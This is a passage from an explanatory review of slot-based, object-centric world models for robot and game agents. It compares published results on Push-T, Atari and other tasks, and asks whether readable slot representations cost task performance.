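| Encoder | Agent's position supplied | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
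|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Without the agent's position or slot hiding, the better-bound slots scored 10 points higher than the weaker ones. Supplying the position barely helped the better-bound slots, and hiding slots made them perform worse. The weaker slots also reached 85.3%, but only with both aids. The researchers suspect that hiding slots teaches the model to rely on the supplied position instead of learning how objects interact.

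The 10-point gap may partly come from differences other than binding. SlotContrast used features from the newer DINOv3. Its slots also keep their order, so the planner can compare them directly, whereas VideoSAUR's slots have to be matched again at every step.

The last row implies that an agent whose slots visibly fail to separate the objects can plan as well as one whose slots separate them cleanly, so a high success rate does not show that the slots are readable.

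Finally, the researchers changed the scenes after training and compared their slot model with DINO-WM and LeWM, two planners without slots. LeWM compresses each image into a single vector and learns its image encoder from scratch. When objects in Push-T changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rates, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original scores. All three failed when objects changed shape, which also changes how they move when pushed.

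DINO-WM was about as robust as the slot model, so Nazirjonov and colleagues credit much of the robustness to the frozen pretrained features that both models use. If they had compared the slot model only with LeWM, they could easily have credited all of it to the slots.

### Where the wins come from

| Agent with slots | Task | Compared with | Object information or pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
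| SLATE with PPO | Finding the odd one out | CNN with PPO | Slots pretrained on a million images | 95% against 21% |
| OC-STORM | 26 Atari games | STORM | Objects marked by hand, pretrained segmentation | Mean 135% against 114%, medians nearly equal |
| Dyn-O | Predicting Procgen games | DreamerV3 | SAM 2 masks during training | Better video score (FVD) in all six games |
| SOLD | Reaching for the odd one out | DreamerV3 | Slots pretrained on random behaviour | 92% against 15% |
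| SOLD | Picking up a block of known colour | DreamerV3 | Slots pretrained on random behaviour | 86% against 97% |
| STICA | Pressing the right button | DreamerV3 | None | Reward 9.1 against 4.3 |
| STICA | Moving to a goal area | DreamerV3 | None | Reward 15.7 against 16.1 |
| ObjectZero | Reaching, lifting | EfficientZeroV2 | Frozen pretrained slots | About equal |
| COMET | Eight varied tasks | UniZero and slot agents | Frozen pretrained slots | Higher average early in training |
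| Causal-JEPA | Push-T | DINO-WM | Frozen pretrained slots, agent's position | 89% against 91%, over eight times faster |
| Slot-MPC | Stacking blocks | Same method without slots | Pretrained slots, demonstrations | 42% against 20% |
| DLPWM | Lifting a cube | DreamerV3 | World model pretrained on recorded data | Similar predictions, worse at lifting |

The largest gaps come from tasks that require the agent to compare or choose between objects, and slot researchers designed several of these tasks. The tasks are still relevant, since a household robot often has to pick one object out of several. But an average over them is weak evidence of how well an agent would walk, drive or play a maze game. The gaps can also depend on the baseline. DreamerV3 came much closer to SOLD when the robot had to push the odd one out instead of reaching for it.

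Much of OC-STORM's gain comes from being given object information, since it improved little in games where the segmentation network missed something. This information also means it doesn't have to discover objects, which is the hardest part for most slot models. Pretrained features seem to explain most of the robustness to new colours and backgrounds.

The comparisons that change the fewest parts of an agent give more modest results. Replacing EfficientZeroV2's undivided state with slots made no clear difference, and removing the slots from Slot-MPC hurt performance only on the two harder tasks. Both comparisons rely on small tests in simulators, but they are better evidence about slots than a comparison between two agents that differ in almost everything.

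### What readability itself costs

None of these studies measures how the readability of an agent's slots affects its task performance. That would require several versions of one agent whose slots differ in how easily a person can read them. Each version would need a task score and a readability score, which could come from probes or slot interventions. Nazirjonov and colleagues come closest. On Push-T, they found no trade-off between task performance and mask quality, which is one part of readability, but they did not check whether a person could read the contents of the slots.

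Some of the other experiments suggest that more readable object representations may lead to worse performance. Zhang and colleagues also gave STORM the object masks instead of Cutie's vectors. A person can easily read a mask, but the average score was only 107.2%, lower than STORM without any object information and far below the 134.8% with vectors. They attribute this to the low resolution of the masks and to noise that makes them hard to predict. The vectors can also be at least partly interpreted, since a small decoder trained on 10,000 frames of the game Boxing could redraw the screen, including the players' positions, from the two players' vectors.

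Spieler and colleagues found something similar when they had the planner match the slots' masks to those of the goal picture, instead of matching the slot vectors. Success fell from 42% to 30% on Stack and from 22% to 10% on Square. Matching masks is an easy goal to explain, but it gives large objects too much weight.

Suppose a cube covers 100 pixels and the robot arm covers 2,000. If the cube is in entirely the wrong place, its mask is wrong at 200 pixels, 100 where it is and 100 where it should be. The arm's mask is also wrong at 200 pixels if only 5% of it is out of place. A planner that minimises the total error would give the same weight to that small shift of the arm as to the misplaced cube.

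In both cases, the loss came from a crude readable format, so a better one might avoid it. DLPWM's labelled entries are a more refined format, and its agent still failed to lift the cube. But DLPWM differs from DreamerV3 in many other ways, so this failure doesn't show that the labels hurt performance.
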